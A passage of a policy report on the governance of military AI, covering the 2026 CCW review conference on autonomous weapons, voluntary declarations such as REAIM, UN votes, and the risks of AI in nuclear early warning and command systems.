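On 29 October 2026, less than three weeks before the review conference, the First Committee voted on its yearly resolution on autonomous weapons. Løvold reports 163 votes in favour, five against and nine abstentions. The five were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. Support had risen from 156 the year before, and the wording had become firmer. In 2025 the committee asked the CCW to finish its elements with a view to future negotiation. In 2026 it called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States had voted for the first such resolution in 2023.

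The vote could not bind the CCW, which is a separate treaty with its own members. A state that lost the vote in New York by 163 to five could still veto decisions in Geneva.

The figure also overstates how many governments wanted a treaty. An "instrument" may be a binding protocol or a set of voluntary guidelines, so a state could support the resolution while opposing binding rules, and a yes vote committed it to little because the negotiating happens in another forum. At least 33 of the 163 votes in favour came from governments that are not among the 130 on Automated Decision Research's list. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey did not vote against the resolution, though the diplomats who spoke to Politico say that all four resisted binding rules in Geneva.

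### The veto before the conference

By then Russia had spent several years using the consensus rule against the CCW's routine business. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that in November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the annual meeting's rules of procedure unless the other members restricted observers, so the members met informally. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes. Reaching Critical Will reports that delegations to that meeting skipped the general debate and that its president, a Ugandan diplomat, had been nominated on the understanding that the meeting would be short.

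In the week before the review conference, two more annual meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, ended without adopting an agenda. Russia's main target was the European Union. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) explains that the EU has attended as an observer since 1995 and often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". Russia also wanted the chair to stop the whole observer segment if any member complained of a breach. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, and the United States also objected.

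So part of the obstruction had nothing to do with autonomous weapons. Russia blocked meetings about landmines over the same grievance, and would probably have done so even if it had no drones to protect. The consensus rule lets a single state block talks on one subject because of a dispute about another. In an article that Løvold quotes, Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus in the CCW has turned from an "aspiration" into a "requirement without which action is impossible".

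### The review conference

The conference had before it a draft mandate for negotiating a protocol, circulated on 23 October by Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons. It provided for 15 days of talks in 2027 and 15 in 2028, compared with 10 days for the expert group in 2026. The seven leading supporters had wanted 25 days and a finished draft within one year.

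Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia blocked the agenda in the opening session on Monday 16 November, in a dispute over observers' rights. The members got around the veto by negotiating informally, without the EU and other observers in the room. Stanciuc, citing NPR, writes that the United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Unlike Russia's procedural objection, this was a substantive offer, but it would have postponed any result until the early 2030s and ruled out a binding one.

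A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week. By Thursday evening, delegates had put square brackets, which mark disputed wording in diplomatic drafts, around all its operative parts. The most detailed public account of what followed comes from Løvold, who relied partly on what delegates said about a closed meeting. The table lists the drafts in order.

| When | Wording on the table | What it would have meant |
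|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" a protocol by 2028 | Treaty talks, with a result that binds the states that join |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | Either treaty talks or something close to the 2023 mandate |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | A binding text that mainly spells out existing law |
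| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with some binding and some voluntary provisions, and a "presumption" that it would be a protocol | A mixed text, with a treaty as the default form |
| Later that night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | A mixed text, with no default form |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Legal form left open, but some limits required |
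| About 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Legal form left open, and no limits required |

According to Løvold, Thursday's brackets reflected pressure from the United States and Russia. Under other changes that day, the new text would have mostly "clarified" or "codified" existing law and added rules only "where necessary", which closely followed the two countries' legal argument. The "framework protocol" was an attempt to compromise with them, but few delegates seemed to know what it was. The CCW is itself a framework, and its protocols are supposed to contain the specific rules.

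From Friday afternoon, Russia was the main obstacle. The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Delegates suspected a tactic, but the supporters could not check the claim before the conference ended, and they kept making concessions. At about two in the morning they dropped the reference to binding elements, but Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Both phrases were gone by half past three, and negotiators announced the deal an hour later.

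Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria were among the states that softened their positions in the final hours. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they were afraid of leaving with nothing. The supporters accepted a mandate that aimed at less than a protocol. Løvold reported that Stop Killer Robots had told governments before the conference to reject any such mandate, calling it "a meaningless waste of resources".

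### What did the change of words do?

The decision gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument under international humanitarian law. Jurist reports that the group is to recommend either a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and that states will decide between them afterwards. According to Politico, the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument.

Dropping the word "protocol" from the mandate matters more than replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate", despite the argument over the verb. Voluntary guidelines would have looked like a failure under a mandate for a protocol, but they would fully satisfy the new one. "Elaborate" can simply mean "draft", and it can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty, which the Assembly adopted in 2024.

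Russia and the United States would have kept a veto even under the original proposal, because members would have had to adopt the finished protocol by consensus. The new wording gives them another chance to use it, since they can object to a paragraph during drafting and then, in 2028, to making the text binding. Before then, states that want a treaty may have to choose between weaker rules that are binding and strong rules that are voluntary.

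Even so, the new mandate goes further than earlier ones. In 2021 the group was to elaborate "possible measures", and in 2023 to formulate the "elements" of an instrument. It now has to draft the instrument itself. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called the decision "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The change in mandate gives that view some support. The ICRC had asked for binding rules within a year, a request backed by Guterres and Pope Leo. It said it regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate them.

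The ICRC's judgement fits the evidence better. The talks took five years to move from "possible measures" to "an instrument", while armies fielded many of the weapons in question. The latest step also depends on states that spent the week removing any wording that would have committed them to a result.

### What would a treaty without the main military powers achieve?

If the CCW had decided by a two-thirds majority, a decision would have required 86 of its 128 members. If the 98 states in the campaign's count were all members and voted together, they would have passed that threshold by twelve votes, and treaty negotiations would now be under way. To that extent, the consensus rule explains the outcome. Removing Russia's veto alone would not have been enough, because the United States or any of the allies that resisted binding rules could have blocked the same text.

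But members choose which protocols to join. The United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly have stayed out of one on autonomous weapons, and all three have reportedly used AI to choose or strike targets in recent wars. The treaty would not have applied to American planning in Iran or Russian drones in Ukraine. It also could not easily have restricted their supply chains, since a treaty without the United States would not oblige Washington to control parts such as the American-made module reportedly found in Russia's V2U drone.

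A treaty negotiated outside the CCW would still bind its members, including any that later acquire these weapons, and would give their courts and parliaments a clear rule to apply. A member that fought alongside American forces would have to ask which weapons they were using, and might refuse to take part in some operations. The treaty might also make the weapons less acceptable to states that never signed it, as supporters of the 1997 landmine ban say happened with mines. Grete Herlofson, who heads the Norwegian Red Cross, has urged Norway to prepare a process outside the CCW modeled on that ban.

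The opponents' behaviour is some evidence that they expect effects like these. Russia and the United States spent a week fighting over the mandate for a protocol, which they would have had little reason to do if it could not affect states that stayed out. They could have let the others negotiate and then declined to join. Other explanations are possible, especially for Russia, which was also using the conference to punish the EU. American officials may have thought that voluntary guidelines would do more good.

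A treaty without the military powers would burden some countries more than others. A country that borders Russia would give up weapons that Russia kept, and might decide not to join even if it supported the treaty in principle. This problem and the wish to keep the military powers in the talks help explain why the treaty's supporters stayed with the CCW for so long and accepted so little from it.

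Even a strong protocol would not have covered nuclear weapons. The CCW deals with conventional arms, and the GGE on LAWS opened its December 2025 definition with a bracketed phrase that confined it to the convention's scope. Any limit on AI in nuclear systems has to come from outside the CCW, but it would still need the support of several of the same governments. Four of the five states that voted against the 2026 resolution on autonomous weapons, all except Belarus, have nuclear weapons of their own.

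## What have voluntary declarations on military AI achieved?

While the talks on autonomous weapons continued in Geneva, some governments pursued voluntary texts that no state could veto, since each could choose whether to endorse them. Since 2023, these efforts have produced three summit documents and an American-led declaration, all on military AI in general. These texts gave governments a shared list of good practices and helped bring decision-support software and other military uses onto the UN's agenda. It is much harder to show that they changed how any army builds or uses AI. In 2026, neither the United States nor China endorsed the latest text.

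### Who endorsed which text

The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. Its outcome document, the "Call to Action" (REAIM, 2023), has 25 points, mostly about research, training and sharing experience. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law, 57 governments agreed to it, including the United States and China. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not join them, and the organisers had not invited Russia.

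At the same summit, the US State Department presented its own Political Declaration, a list of twelve measures such as legal reviews, testing and oversight by senior officials. Eight months later, no other state had publicly endorsed it. The department revised the text, and on 1 November Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had signed up (Steene and Jenks 2023, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*). The total reached 47 that month (Vergun 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*) and 58 by the end of 2024 (Palayer and Bruun 2025, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI). China did not join. The U.S. State Department's (2023) list includes Britain, Germany and Japan, but also San Marino, whose armed forces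 are mostly ceremonial.

The revised declaration dropped the first version's references to "appropriate levels of human judgment" and to further talks on how to apply the measures to arms exports. It added a reference to automation bias, which training is supposed to reduce.

More than 90 states sent representatives to the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, and 61 supported its "Blueprint for Action" at the close, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). Palayer and Bruun count 63 supporters. China, India and Israel attended but did not endorse the text. The organizers again did not invite Russia, this time explicitly because of its invasion of Ukraine.

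The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, was delayed from September 2025 to February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 states present signed its "Pathways to Action" at the time, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 signatories. Three of them, France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, have nuclear weapons.

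| Text | States endorsing | United States | China | Sentence on human control of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | 57 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Political Declaration, first version, February 2023 | No public endorsers besides its author | Author | No | Yes |
| Political Declaration, revised version, November 2023 | 32 at first, 58 by the end of 2024 | Author | No | No |
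| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 at the close, 63 later | Yes | No | Yes |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 on the day, 45 later | No | No | No |

About two-thirds of the states at Seoul supported the outcome by the close, compared with about two-fifths at A Coruña. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign joint texts (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). The lists of supporting states provide some evidence for this. The NATO members Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia endorsed the American declaration in 2023 but are not on the A Coruña list, though some of them may not have attended.

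Other observers blamed General Assembly resolutions for drawing support away from the REAIM summits. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, calls this misleading because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsor both the resolutions and the summits. Their sponsorship of both shows that they did not intend a rivalry, but a government could still have decided that one voluntary process was enough.

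### The nuclear sentence

The first version of the American declaration, reproduced in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, called on states to keep people involved in, and in control of, every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because it plausibly extends the promise beyond the launch decision to early-warning software.

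The sentence is missing from the November version, which AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) reproduces. Palayer and Bruun, citing an article by a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, write that some states thought the sentence legitimised nuclear weapons and were reluctant to endorse a document that contained it. That article, *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), urged Washington to keep seeking agreement on the nuclear norms it had taken out. So in this case a nuclear-armed state proposed the commitment, and the resistance seems to have come from states opposed to nuclear weapons.

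The REAIM (2024) text from Seoul repeats the sentence almost word for word. It describes human control and involvement as "especially crucial" for the same actions, but adds "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". The added phrase looks like an answer to the complaint about legitimacy, and it seems to have worked, since about 60 states, including the United States, accepted the paragraph. But the paragraph still only stresses that human control is important. It does not commit a nuclear-armed state to any particular procedure or to disclosing its procedures.

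In September 2025, an expert commission set up by the REAIM process recommended a legally binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Five months later, governments meeting in A Coruña only took note of the commission's report. Their own text (REAIM, 2026) does not mention nuclear weapons.

RSIS finds the omission unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. This can't be the whole explanation, because the United States wrote the original sentence and accepted the Seoul version, and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit. Leaving the sentence out also did not win the support of the United States or China. China had joined the United States in affirming human control of nuclear decisions two months after declining to endorse the Seoul text, so it probably had other reasons for staying out.

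The A Coruña document, the newest in the series, does not renew or strengthen the Seoul paragraph. But it builds on the earlier documents and does not withdraw them, so the paragraph still stands for the states that endorsed it.

### Why the United States changed its vote

In autumn 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea brought a resolution to the UN General Assembly affirming that international law applies to military AI. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on uses other than autonomous weapons. Palayer and Bruun say it carried the spirit of the Seoul text into the UN but left out any reference to weapons of mass destruction. The Assembly adopted it in December by 159 votes to two, with five abstentions. The United States voted in favour, and Russia and North Korea voted against.

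The 2025 version added three days of informal talks in Geneva. The United States, the most important supporter of the earlier version, voted no this time, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The First Committee approved the text on 6 November by 166 to five with five abstentions, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025), although Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists 163 in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records the final vote on 1 December as 167 to five, again with five abstentions, which is eight more votes in favour than the earlier version received.

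The resolution creates no regulator and sets no limits, but the American delegation said it risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The Dutch delegate told the committee, "We do not presume a fixed endpoint", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

The United States objected to where the process might lead, though, and that objection has some basis. The Assembly's work on autonomous weapons began in 2023 with a request for governments' views. It added informal consultations in 2024, and by 2026 it was calling for negotiations on an instrument. The resolutions on military AI took the same first two steps, each a year later, so a government that wanted to avoid negotiations might well object to the consultations. Still, the Assembly cannot impose rules on the United States, which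 could have declined to join even a negotiated instrument.

Klare connects the vote with President Trump's aim of winning a "race" for global dominance in AI, and the timing is consistent with that. Under President Biden, the United States wrote a declaration, gathered endorsers for it, endorsed the Seoul text and voted for the 2024 resolution. Within thirteen months of Trump's return to office, it voted against the next resolution and declined to endorse the A Coruña text.

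The Biden and Trump administrations both opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Biden officials offered voluntary rules instead, an approach that Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state who spoke in The Hague, called "responsible speed". The Trump administration came to treat even some voluntary processes as a threat. But on 21 February 2026, about two weeks after A Coruña, the United States and China both endorsed a non-binding declaration at a general AI summit in New Delhi, according to AFP's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Neither government rejects all voluntary texts, so the military subject probably mattered at A Coruña.

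### Russia's objection to side forums

Russia opposed the REAIM approach from the start. In 2024 it complained that the new resolution reflected the views of a non-inclusive group of states and would fragment existing work, such as the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. In 2025 its delegate told the First Committee that the sponsors were promoting "an exclusively Western approach" based on the idea of responsible use, with criteria unknown to humanitarian law. The delegate added that AI could make weapons more effective and reduce errors, and that exaggerating the risks was unacceptable. Iran also objected to "responsible application", which it considered ambiguous and thought could serve to restrict other countries' access to technology.

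Russia's complaint about exclusion has some merit. The organisers kept Russia out of the first two summits, and its army is one of those whose use of AI matters most. Russia's opponents know that a norm written without Russia is unlikely to persuade Russian commanders.

But Russia also opposed the talks in Geneva, which the UN would run and every member state could attend. Its delegate said Russia would vote against the paragraph that set them up, questioned their cost and the role of observers, and proposed using the UN Disarmament Commission instead, which decides by consensus. Russia only abstained on the paragraph that it said promoted the summits, and the committee passed that paragraph by 149 votes to none. Russia seems to care more about being able to block decisions than about keeping the subject inside the UN.

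Supporters of the side forums reply that these forums get results sooner. The Seoul text covered decision-support software and cyber and information operations while the CCW was still discussing what counts as an autonomous weapon. The Seoul text also had a paragraph on nuclear weapons almost fifteen months before the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. The summits influenced the UN too, since the First Committee approved the first Dutch and Korean resolution within two months of the Seoul summit.

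The declarations moved quickly partly because the most likely objector was absent and because the texts required little of governments. The Hague document warned that armies could suffer a "military disadvantage" if they adopted AI too slowly. The Seoul document stressed that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation. Governments that wanted more AI in their forces could endorse both without changing their plans.

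The UN talks of 15 to 17 June 2026 were the first UN gathering of governments and non-governmental organisations on military AI as a whole, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The agenda in UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) set aside the first session for "scene setting". The mandate covered proposals for norms and possible next steps, but it gave the meeting no power to commit anyone to them. The only required product was a factual summary by the UN's disarmament office for the First Committee's autumn session.

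The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes a possible route from these talks to a single permanent forum, but predicts difficulty because so many initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to write norms together. A single forum would fix the problem of inclusion that Russia complains about, and would also bring in the governments that the summits avoided.

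### Has any army changed what it does?

A voluntary text could change routine military practice without a treaty. A defence ministry with no AI policy could use the A Coruña document as a checklist. It would train operators before they use a system in operations, test the system for a defined purpose and write that test into the purchase contract. It would keep records that investigators could follow after a mistake, and it might appoint a senior official for responsible AI. Allies that agree on what "testing" means can compare their results before they fight together. Some of these measures would have been relevant to the school strike in Minab, where several people handled old data without checking it.

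The American declaration came closest to a programme for putting commitments into practice. Its endorsers promised to carry out its measures and to publish "appropriate information" about how they did so. According to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries in March 2024. The endorsers planned three working groups, which Palayer and Bruun describe as covering assurance (testing and safeguards), accountability (training and documentation) and oversight (legal reviews and senior officials).

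It is hard to find a state that adopted a new weapons review, cancelled a system or changed its training because of these texts. The best-known national rules predate them. Britain published its policy on human involvement in 2022, and the Pentagon updated Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, a few weeks before the first summit. Steene and Jenks, two Pentagon officials, one of whom helped develop the declaration, trace its measure on bias to an existing Pentagon principle and cite the directive as an example of senior review. For the United States, then, the declaration mostly described what its policy already required.

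Other endorsers had more to learn from the declaration, and some may have changed their practice quietly. Militaries publish little about training and testing, and the declaration has no deadline or format for reports and no body to collect them. The lack of known examples is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. Without that information, governments also have no good way to tell whether others kept their word, and being able to tell was supposed to be one of the declaration's benefits.

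The United States, which wrote the declaration, had promised to train personnel against automation bias. Yet during the war with Iran, some Central Command staff reportedly trusted Maven too much before the Minab strike. If so, the promise was not enough to prevent the error it described, even in the force that knew these rules best, though one failure doesn't show that the training was useless.

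In 2023 an official at Stop Killer Robots called the declaration an attempt to "radically undermine" the effort to get a treaty. The American proposal in November 2026 for five more years of talks on optional guidelines fits that suspicion. But the United States already opposed a ban in 2018, and support for treaty talks grew while governments were signing these declarations. Opponents of a treaty could offer voluntary texts in its place, but there is little evidence that these texts led supporters to oppose one.

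Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) judge in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that many discussions of AI and security were still exploratory in 2025, with governments agreeing on terms and listing concerns but not working out concrete measures. The A Coruña text is more practical than its predecessors, so a shortage of ideas is no longer the problem. RSIS suggests that any fourth summit should work on putting safeguards into practice instead of producing outcome documents. When the third summit closed, it was unclear whether a fourth would follow.

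## Where does AI enter nuclear weapons systems, and what could go wrong?

The first American declaration on military AI covered actions that inform a decision to use nuclear weapons as well as actions that carry it out. Most possible uses of AI in nuclear forces would inform the decision. AI could play some part in each of the six steps of a nuclear decision: sensors warn of an attack, officers assess the warning, planners prepare responses, advisers brief the leader, the command system sends the order, and the forces deliver the weapons.

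No government has said that it lets AI order the use of nuclear weapons, and the nearest thing to evidence that any does is a disputed claim about Russia's Perimeter system. American commanders have said that AI analyses data for the nuclear forces, but they have not said which data. Outsiders know even less about AI in Russia's and China's nuclear forces.

### Early warning and assessment

Early warning suits machine learning because satellites and radars produce more data than people can review. Developers can train software on infrared images of missile launches to flag anything similar. Officers then check the alarm against other sensors and what they know about the political situation. Software could also combine the sensor readings into one estimate of how likely an attack is.

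In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, said that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that favours limits on nuclear weapons, quoted the statement in a July speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Correll linked AI to "the analysis and interpretation of vast data streams", which could include missile warning but could also mean intelligence reports or maintenance records. His statement is good evidence that the command relies on AI, but only weak evidence about which tasks it uses AI for.

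China is building a layered network of early-warning satellites and radars. The United States believes China may be moving towards launch on warning, a posture that allows nuclear retaliation after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. In 2020 Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's missile force, said that China could react "within a few minutes". But according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Stockholm institute SIPRI, nobody has directly linked AI to this work. It is reasonable to guess, but not established, that a country in a hurry to process more sensor data will use AI for it. The same is true of Russia, which publishes little about how its warning centres work.

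The best-known failure at this stage involved Oko, a partly automated Soviet satellite system. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Sunlight on high clouds had set off the alarm. Petrov told his superiors it was false because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, ground radars had not confirmed the launches, and he had little faith in the new system.

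All three of Petrov's reasons relied on information that was not in the satellite data. A program trained only on infrared images would have had no data on how many missiles a sensible attacker would fire, what the ground radars showed, or whether the program was too new to trust.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very good attack detector produces mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose one assessment in 100,000 concerns a real attack, and the detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the other cases. In 10 million assessments, it would catch 99 of the 100 real attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

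The table shows this case and three variations. All the rates are invented for illustration. No nuclear missile attack has ever happened, so nobody can measure the true rates.

| Case | Real alarms in 10 million assessments | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Ten times fewer false alarms | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Two independent detectors must agree | 98 | 10 | 91% |
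| Crisis: one assessment in 1,000 concerns a real attack | 9,900 | 9,990 | 50% |

A tenfold improvement in the software still leaves about ten false alarms for every real one. Adding another detector helps far more, provided their errors are independent. Ground radars served this purpose in 1983, since the clouds that can cause a false alarm on an infrared satellite don't affect radar in the same way. The Pentagon also says its own option to launch before enemy warheads land depends on warning from several independent sensors. If engineers fed the satellite and radar data through the same AI model, one flaw in the model could produce both alarms, and much of this protection would be lost.

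An officer has much better reason to believe a false alarm during a crisis. If the crisis makes an attack a hundred times more likely, half of the same detector's alarms are real. Petrov's alarm came at a tense time, after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month.

Designers can usually reduce false alarms by making a detector less sensitive, but it then misses more attacks. Su and colleagues think governments' fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike could lead them to adopt AI more widely and quickly, before they have tested it enough.

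### Planning and advice to the leader

Planners choose targets, match weapons to them and prepare options long before a crisis, but may have to revise those options quickly if mobile targets move. AI could speed up this work, much as Maven speeds up conventional strikes. Correll's predecessor at Strategic Command said in October 2024 that advanced AI gave "decision advantage" and had potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". These remarks show what the command hopes to gain, but do not establish that AI drafts American nuclear plans.

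In a crisis, the same software could help advisers brief the leader. Some advocates of AI also want it to help commanders, including the president, choose a response. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries that an algorithm would give commanders under pressure a fixed list of options and leave no room for more creative ones. A president with ten minutes to decide is unlikely to think of an option that isn't on the list.

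Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has a related concern about software that merges many sources into one picture. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) quotes him as saying that such software may give leaders "false confidence" in what they see. A merged picture can hide how thin the evidence is, for instance if three reports on the screen all come from one satellite.

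Most of the public evidence on Russia and China at these steps is about what experts want. Western studies find that Russian specialists broadly favour keeping people at the centre of decisions on nuclear use. The Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying has warned that people may doubt an opaque system's output in an emergency, just when they need to rely on it. There is no public example of a language model drafting nuclear options for a leader in any of the three countries.

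### Sending the order: Russia's Perimeter system

AI could help route an order around damaged radio links or cables, though for now this is conjecture. The automation that worries people most at this step is Perimeter, which Soviet engineers devised in the 1970s so that the country could strike back even if an attack had killed its leaders. Western writers call it the Dead Hand.

*Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig 2026) describes a Soviet system for nuclear retaliation in which people start the process. Once the early-warning system detected a nuclear attack, the leadership could issue a "preliminary command" that prepared the way for retaliation. If the leadership then fell silent and nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil, officers in a protected bunker could launch command missiles, which would broadcast the launch order in flight to the surviving forces. In November 1984, American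 intelligence watched the Soviet Union fire two long-range missiles 40 minutes apart. An early public account, Blair (1993), identified the launches as an exercise of this system.

Experts disagree about how much the officers in the bunker decide. Blair, a former American missile launch officer, wrote that the system could launch thousands of warheads automatically. In ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, the historian David Hoffman describes the officers as a "human firewall" with criteria to apply and says the system "wasn't fully automatic". Hoffman also reports a dispute over whether such officers would stop to think or simply follow their drill, so even if the system isn't fully automatic, it is uncertain how much human judgment they add.

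In September 2026 three news organisations, the Sunday Times, Danwatch and the Dossier Center, published an investigation of the command bunker inside Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals. The investigation found that Russia has greatly expanded and modernised the site, according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026). Yesina's *Russia has modernised the "Perimeter" nuclear retaliation system* (2026), published in the Russian government's own newspaper, reports that the journalists used procurement records showing large deliveries of building materials between 2018 and 2024.

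Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces whom the Dossier Center quotes in its story, says Russia never switched off the Dead Hand, despite many headlines saying Russia had brought it back. He also says nothing in the evidence points to a change in how the system works.

*Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) reports a more alarming claim from one of Perimeter's developers, who says the modernised system can proceed without the final human decision once someone has activated it in the relevant mode. So far, this developer is the only source for the claim. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an exiled opponent of the Kremlin and founder of the Dossier Center, has reasons to publicise it, though that doesn't make it false. Deliveries of building materials can't confirm or refute the claim, because they show the size of a bunker but not what its computers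 may do.

If the developer is right, people would still have to activate the system beforehand, but nobody could stop a mistake at the last step. The system would not need AI to be fully automatic, because it could follow fixed criteria, such as loss of contact and signs of nuclear explosions. A ban on "AI" in nuclear command could therefore miss the most automated system that outsiders know of, unless it also covered older kinds of automation.

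### Delivery

AI can help a missile find its way and recognise its target. Russia has presented Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, as able to cross an ocean without a crew, but how much of its navigation uses AI is not public. Analysts also expect AI to improve the guidance of Chinese and American missiles and help them get past defences.

The clearest recent case involves a conventional weapon, the BrahMos cruise missile. India fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistan in May 2025, and a Pakistani research institute says they carried AI-based guidance and target recognition. One strike hit the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near the centres that control Pakistan's nuclear weapons. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead.

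### How could an error lead to nuclear use?

*Shorter decision time.* Petrov had minutes to decide, and he used them to notice that the alarm made no sense. AI can speed up attacks as well as analysis. If faster planning and better guidance let one side strike sooner, the other has less time to catch its own mistakes and may automate more of its response to keep up. Pakistan already has a strong reason to automate because it is so close to India.

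*Automation bias.* Petrov distrusted Oko partly because it was new. An officer would find it much harder to overrule software that had given no false alarm in ten years, so the bias could get worse as the software improves. The reported overreliance on Maven before the Minab strike suggests that training may not be enough to prevent this.

*Corrupted data.* Machine learning needs many examples, but there have been few nuclear crises and no nuclear missile attacks. Developers have to rely on test launches, exercises and simulations, which may differ from a real attack or crisis in ways that nobody notices. An enemy could also tamper with the training data, so that the software fails to detect a certain kind of missile or reports one that isn't there. Because it is hard to trace how such software reaches its output, the damage might stay hidden until a crisis. Admiral Correll seems alert to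 the general problem. He said in August that control of information may come to matter as much as control of territory, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026).

*Shared systems.* Some satellites, radars and command posts serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Analysts think data from China's early-warning sensors goes to joint theatre command posts, which also direct conventional operations. An enemy might attack such a post to win a conventional battle, and Chinese leaders might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war. Targeting software could make this mistake more likely. A program that proposes hundreds of targets a day could list a command post without flagging its nuclear role, much as Maven reportedly listed the school in Minab. The closer integration that Strategic Command hopes for would bring military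 benefits, but would also create more systems that serve both forces.

A nuclear-armed state deters attack only if enough of its weapons would survive to strike back. To survive, submarines hide at sea and mobile launchers move around on land. AI could help an enemy find both by searching sonar recordings and satellite images for faint traces. In May 2024, a report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that AI and other advances could expose American submarines, and proposed mobile land-based missiles as insurance. But in 2018, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing had written that China and Russia feared better technology would find mobile land-based launchers.

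This fear can do harm even if the technology does not work. A government that doubts its weapons would survive an attack may build more of them or prepare to launch on warning. In a crisis, it may be more tempted to strike first. Launch on warning would make each false alarm more dangerous, because nobody could call the missiles back.

### What language models did in simulated crises

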